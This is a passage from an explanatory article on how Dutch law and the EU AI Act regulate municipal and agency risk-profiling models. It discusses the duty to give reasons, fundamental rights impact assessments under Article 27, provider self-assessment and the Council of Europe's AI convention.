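This explanation would reach the person affected, who could use it in court, whereas a completed FRAIA may never leave the organisation. The Council of State had already required public bodies to disclose the data, choices and assumptions behind AERIUS, an official calculation tool, so that the other side could challenge them. al Khatib and colleagues want public bodies to provide the information earlier, with the original decision, because people need it to decide whether to object. They think the duty to give reasons, strictly speaking, already requires this, but that most automated decisions don't meet it. Their evidence that public bodies rarely explain their algorithms is thin, because it consists of automated decisions they have received themselves.

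The letter would have to justify the choice of a model because design choices affect people well before an official decides anything. One such choice is the cut-off score above which a file gets a check, and no statistical rule determines which cut-off is better. Suppose 500 of a municipality's 10,000 welfare files contain an error. With a low cut-off, the model might select 2,000 files and catch 400 of the errors, but 1,600 people whose files are in order would also be checked. With a high cut-off, it might select 600 files and catch 200 errors, which would reduce the number of needless checks to 400 but leave 300 errors unnoticed.

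According to the article, a model's selections matter even when an official examines each file before taking a decision, because the check itself can be a burden. In checks on student grants, officials visited homes and sometimes requested records of train journeys. If a model selects one group more often, that group bears more of these intrusions. A high risk score may also reinforce an official's prejudice.

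The same argument also shows a gap in the proposal, because the duty to give reasons applies only to decisions. If the model selects someone and an official visits them at home, but they turn out to have done nothing wrong, they may never receive a decision and so would get no explanation.

It is also uncertain how well a letter can explain a complex model. In the article on algoprudence, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt had written that the limits of statistics make it hard to meet the wish for an explanation in natural language. The later proposal still requires one. A municipality could respond with a general description that is of little use to the recipient, or it could stop using models it cannot explain. Stopping might be a good outcome, but the rule would then restrict the technology as well as make it more transparent. Public bodies also often keep their selection criteria secret because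 they fear that disclosure would undermine their checks. The article mentions this fear but doesn't specify how much a body could withhold.

The second proposal concerns policy rules, in which a public body states how it will use its discretion. Dutch unemployment law, for example, requires people to be "available" for work. To automate that condition, someone has to turn it into something a computer can check, such as a minimum number of job applications in a given period. Choices like this can end up in technical documents that outsiders never see. Al Khatib and colleagues want public bodies to publish these choices, but they don't propose a general duty to do so, because it would be hard to say when a habit has become a fixed policy and because the duty would limit the freedom of municipalities. They would first like to see what the new duty to give reasons achieves.

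### Telling people about profiling

People can also ask for information before there is a decision to challenge. Meuwese and her Leiden colleague Fatma Çapkurt studied what public bodies tell citizens about profiling. They concluded that public bodies inform people too little, too late or not at all, according to Leiden University's *Tools for public authorities to be more transparent about algorithmic profiling* (2025).

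One reason for the study was indirect discrimination at DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from home receive a higher grant, and DUO used an algorithm to select some of them for checks. One criterion was whether a student's registered address was closer to their parents' home than to their school or university. Officials based this fixed rule on experience, without machine learning, so a review of algorithms that covered only complex AI could easily miss it.

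The project produced a "roadmap" (Brinkman, Çapkurt and Meuwese, 2025) meant to help municipal officials who work on social security meet citizens' need for information and comply with the law. A companion leaflet, *Wat kunnen burgers doen en vragen?* (Bazzi, Brinkman and colleagues, 2025), explains what citizens can do and ask when a municipality gives them a risk score. FRAIA structures discussion among officials, while these documents prepare officials and citizens to talk to each other. Neither document creates new rights, and the leaflet helps only citizens who suspect that a score exists and have the time and confidence to ask about it.

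Better information also doesn't settle whether the government should profile people at all. The Dutch state commission (Staatscommissie) report *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026) examines whether data-driven profiling is compatible with a government that wants to prevent discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority advised that, under five conditions, public bodies may use risk profiling without specific legislation, and the cabinet adopted that advice. Çapkurt (2025) objects that this advice overlooks additional requirements in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The SyRI judgment was also based on the Convention, but it left open what a lawful system would look like.

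## What must be assessed under the EU AI Act, and what does Meuwese make of it?

If a municipality wants to use a model to select welfare recipients for re-examination, the AI Act requires the company that makes the model to assess it and the municipality to assess how it will use the model. These duties apply only if the model is an AI system and counts as high-risk.

### Which systems count

The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The childcare benefits model learned its risk factors from past applications, so a model like it would be an AI system. Officials wrote DUO's rule about the distance between a student's address and the parents' home, so the Act would probably not cover it. Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024), in *De Europese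 AI-verordening*, note that commentators often read the definition as covering every algorithm, and warn against assuming this too quickly.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside check, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, from education and employment to border control. It includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A supplier would have only a weak argument that a model which selects files for re-examination does not evaluate eligibility, since the purpose of a re-examination is to find out whether people still qualify.

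A listed system is exempt from the high-risk requirements if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider has to document this conclusion and register the system in an EU database, but nobody has to approve it beforehand. A program that sorts incoming applications by subject might qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so the welfare model can't qualify.

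### What the provider assesses

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them and test the result. The system must also meet requirements on data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. The conformity assessment checks whether the system meets these requirements.

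For most systems in Annex III, the provider carries out this check itself. An outside body has to do it for safety components of regulated products and, in some circumstances, for biometric systems. Providers can rely on harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A system that complies with them is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Meuwese and Wolswinkel conclude that the real harmonisation happens when these organisations draft the standards. Member states can encourage their authorities to join the drafting and object to a finished standard, but otherwise they mostly have to follow.

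### What Article 27 requires of the deployer

The provider cannot know exactly how each customer will use its system, so the FRIA is meant to cover that specific use. Article 27 binds public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as education or healthcare. It also binds companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Other private deployers are exempt, so a supermarket chain that screens job applicants with a high-risk system does not need a FRIA. The duty also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, and of regulated products.

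A FRIA has six elements. For the welfare model, the municipality might fill them in as follows.

1. *The process in which it will use the system.* The model scores all 10,000 welfare files, and officials re-examine the people above a cut-off score.
2. *The period and frequency of use.* The municipality plans to run the model every three months for two years.
3. *The people and groups likely to be affected.* These are the recipients, their partners and children, and groups that the model may select more often, such as people with low literacy.
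4. *The specific risks of harm to them.* Officials may visit people at home whose files are in order, or the model may discriminate indirectly. Here the municipality has to take account of the information that the provider supplies about the system.
5. *Human oversight.* The municipality describes who can set a score aside and how it will follow the provider's instructions on oversight.
6. *Measures if the risks materialise.* It decides who can stop the model and where recipients can complain.

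The municipality has to do this before it first uses the system, and must update any information it considers out of date. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider. If its data protection impact assessment already covers part of the work, the FRIA complements that document. The municipality then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, which supervises compliance with the Act. It uses a template questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. Public bodies also have to enter a summary of the findings in the EU database.

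Article 27 mostly requires description. The municipality must name the risk of discrimination, but it does not have to show that the model is proportionate, consult welfare recipients, or give up the model if the risks remain high. The authority receives the results but does not have to approve them. Other laws can still forbid the model, but the municipality could complete all six elements without discovering this. *Grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (2025), a guide from the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, stresses that no general checklist can capture fundamental rights, because the effects depend on the system and its context. The institute also expects the protection to depend partly on the standards, guidelines and templates that make the Act's abstract duties concrete.

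### A second-best choice

Meuwese and Wolswinkel's 2024 article contains only one sentence on Article 27, and it mentions only the article's application to public authorities. They are more interested in the AI Act's form as product-safety law, which they call a second-best choice because the EU treaties contain no specific power to regulate AI. The EU had to rely mainly on its power to harmonise the internal market. Critics objected that AI is not a product in the classical sense, but this legal basis made it hard for the legislature to meet their objection.

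An ordinary product such as a lift is largely finished when the manufacturer sells it, but one company may train an AI model, another may adapt it and a third may build it into software that it keeps updating. In Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese on EU's impending AI regulation*, Meuwese asked what counts as a substantial change to an AI product, and what happens if a user modifies it. Under the final Act, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, which partly answers the second question. A municipality that retrains a purchased model on its own files could therefore become responsible for the conformity assessment as well as the FRIA.

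The requirements are also open to interpretation. On the day the Commission published its proposal, Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2021), in *De Europese AI-verordening*, warned that large technology companies could start a sophisticated legal word game over terms such as "sufficiently transparent". But they saw no real alternative to such terms, because the technologies differ so much and change so fast that someone has to work out what the norms mean for each system.

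They proposed judging the Act by whether it would protect citizens better against systems like SyRI and the practices in the childcare benefits scandal. The final text does so only in part. The provider of such a model would have to document it, and a supervisor could demand the documents, whereas the government withheld SyRI's risk model even from the court. The people whom the model selects gain less. The Act gives them a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision with serious consequences for them on a high-risk system. Like the duty to give reasons that Meuwese and her co-authors propose for Dutch law, this right may not help people whom officials check and then clear.

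### Should providers assess themselves?

Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2022), in *Een Wet op de Artificiële Intelligentie?*, pointed out that the system relies largely on self-supervision, despite the attention to new supervisors. The Commission defended this approach as flexible because providers can choose how to meet the requirements as the technology develops. It added in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. Providers also know their own data and design choices better than outsiders.

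Flexibility is a good argument for open requirements, but an outside body could check those too. The shortage of auditors is a better reason for self-assessment, though it becomes a weaker one as auditors gain experience. The provider has the technical knowledge, but it also has a commercial interest in a favourable result. An outside check seems most useful for a system like the welfare model, where the people at risk are not the customers and cannot switch to another product.

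Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, are more critical than Meuwese and Wolswinkel. They argue that many key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress, and that the Act may deliver far less than it promises. Meuwese and Wolswinkel report the fear that providers will shape the standards to suit themselves, especially if consumer organisations are poorly represented. But they also explain that the Commission wanted a public alternative to the norms that large technology companies were setting in practice, and wanted to keep those companies' cooperation. Neither pair could draw on experience with the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply when they wrote.

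### The individual, and the Council of Europe's convention

In 2022, Meuwese and Wolswinkel wrote that the individual confronted with an AI system was almost absent from the proposed AI Act. They contrasted it with the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights of their own and sometimes requires a data protection impact assessment. The proposal had no such rights and no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but the final Act has a FRIA, a right to complain to the supervisor and a right to an explanation. By 2024, they thought such additions were showing the limits of a product-safety framework.

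Dutch law may in some respects go further. According to the 2022 article, the Council of State has suggested that the duty to prepare decisions carefully could oblige a public body to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. That duty would not depend on the Act's definition of AI, so it could also cover a simple rule like DUO's.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took a different approach in its Framework Convention on AI. The convention obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to maintain measures for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States. In 2023, during the negotiations, Meuwese called the convention's approach smart from the citizen's perspective. If a municipality's AI system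 discriminates against someone but meets the EU's product requirements, that person will find it hard to bring a case under the Act. According to Leiden University, she expected the convention to make it much easier for citizens to get justice.

For people in the EU, that now looks optimistic. The Commission did all it could to keep the convention in line with the Act. Meuwese and Wolswinkel give the example of an early draft that required every party to be able to ban certain uses of AI. Member states could not have complied, because the Act fully harmonises most of the rules. The convention's final text only obliges parties to examine whether a ban is needed. The EU also decided to implement the convention exclusively through the Act and other EU law. A welfare recipient would therefore still rely largely on the Act, alongside existing discrimination law.

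Meuwese and Wolswinkel think the arrangement helps the EU because it strengthens the EU's claim to regulate AI, more than the treaties justify, and because other parties to the convention may use the Act as a blueprint. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) analyse the two instruments together in *Regulating AI from Europe*. ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the convention's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

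### The Act's own impact assessment

The Commission assessed the impact of the AI Act before proposing it. It compared a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, rules for high-risk systems and rules for all AI. It chose rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a negative opinion on the draft assessment after a meeting in December 2020. The Commission revised the draft substantially, and the Board approved it in March 2021, a month before the proposal came out.

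Meuwese observed in her earlier work that the reasons in an impact assessment may need updating after the final vote. Her articles with Wolswinkel do not apply this point to the AI Act, but the FRIA is a good example. Parliament introduced it in its amendments of June 2023, which would have required nearly all deployers of Annex III systems to carry out a FRIA and most of them to involve representatives of the people affected. Deployers who could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. Negotiations with the Council reduced these requirements to the present Article 27.

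The 2021 assessment could not help anyone choose between the two versions. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, but it did not estimate the cost of a FRIA because nobody had proposed one yet. Since Parliament and the Council generally do not assess their own amendments, they probably narrowed the FRIA without systematically comparing what deployers would save with what the people affected would lose.

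Generative AI also made the assessment outdated. The proposal mainly concerned systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT arrived. According to Meuwese and Wolswinkel, legislators could not simply extend the high-risk checks to these models, because even the developers lack the necessary insight. For example, nobody could meaningfully show that training data scraped from the whole internet are as free of errors as possible. Providers instead have to publish a summary of the training content, a much weaker requirement.

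The Commission had also expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Meuwese and Wolswinkel compare this with a 2023 study by the organisation Applied AI, which classified 18% of its sample as high-risk. The difference is hard to interpret because the sample may not represent the market and the list of high-risk uses was still changing.

### Deadlines, supervision and two risks

Under the 2024 text, Article 27 and most of the other high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. For systems in Annex III, it proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date. In its appraisal for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government called the postponement an important change. Like the other omnibus packages of 2025, this one came without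 an impact assessment. A municipality's deadline now depends on the outcome of the proposal.

The Netherlands has also been slow to set up supervision. The draft implementing bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would make the data protection authority the supervisor for AI in public benefits, so a municipality would send its FRIA there. The bill would also let supervisors impose fines for breaches of Article 27, which is missing from the Act's own list of duties with a maximum fine. Member states should have had their supervisors in place by August 2025, but the government didn't publish the draft for consultation until 20 April 2026. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the cabinet accepted that the Dutch law would probably take effect later than the Act requires. According to a note from the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, part of the economics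 ministry, the cabinet would next discuss the bill around the summer, and the Council of State would then give its advice.

Meuwese discussed the draft in a 2026 editorial for *RegelMaat*, a Dutch journal on legislation. Four years earlier, she and Wolswinkel had urged the national legislature to consider what Dutch law should add to the Act. Dutch law can add duties for deployers of high-risk systems, because the Act's duties for them do not displace their other duties under national law. According to Conventus Law, however, the government wants a "pure and low-burden" implementation and adds no national requirements in the bill. A duty to explain algorithms, such as the one Meuwese and her colleagues propose, would therefore need another bill.

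At the end of their 2024 article, Meuwese and Wolswinkel name two risks of the legal uncertainty around the Act. Organisations may do more than the law requires, as some did under the General Data Protection Regulation, or they may avoid AI altogether, particularly because they are unsure what being a deployer involves. The article offers no figures for either prediction, but shifting deadlines and delays in putting a supervisor in place make both more plausible. A cautious municipality might carry out a FRIA for a simple spreadsheet. Or it might drop its model and let officials choose whom to re-examine, although officials can discriminate too and the Act does not require anyone to assess how they choose.
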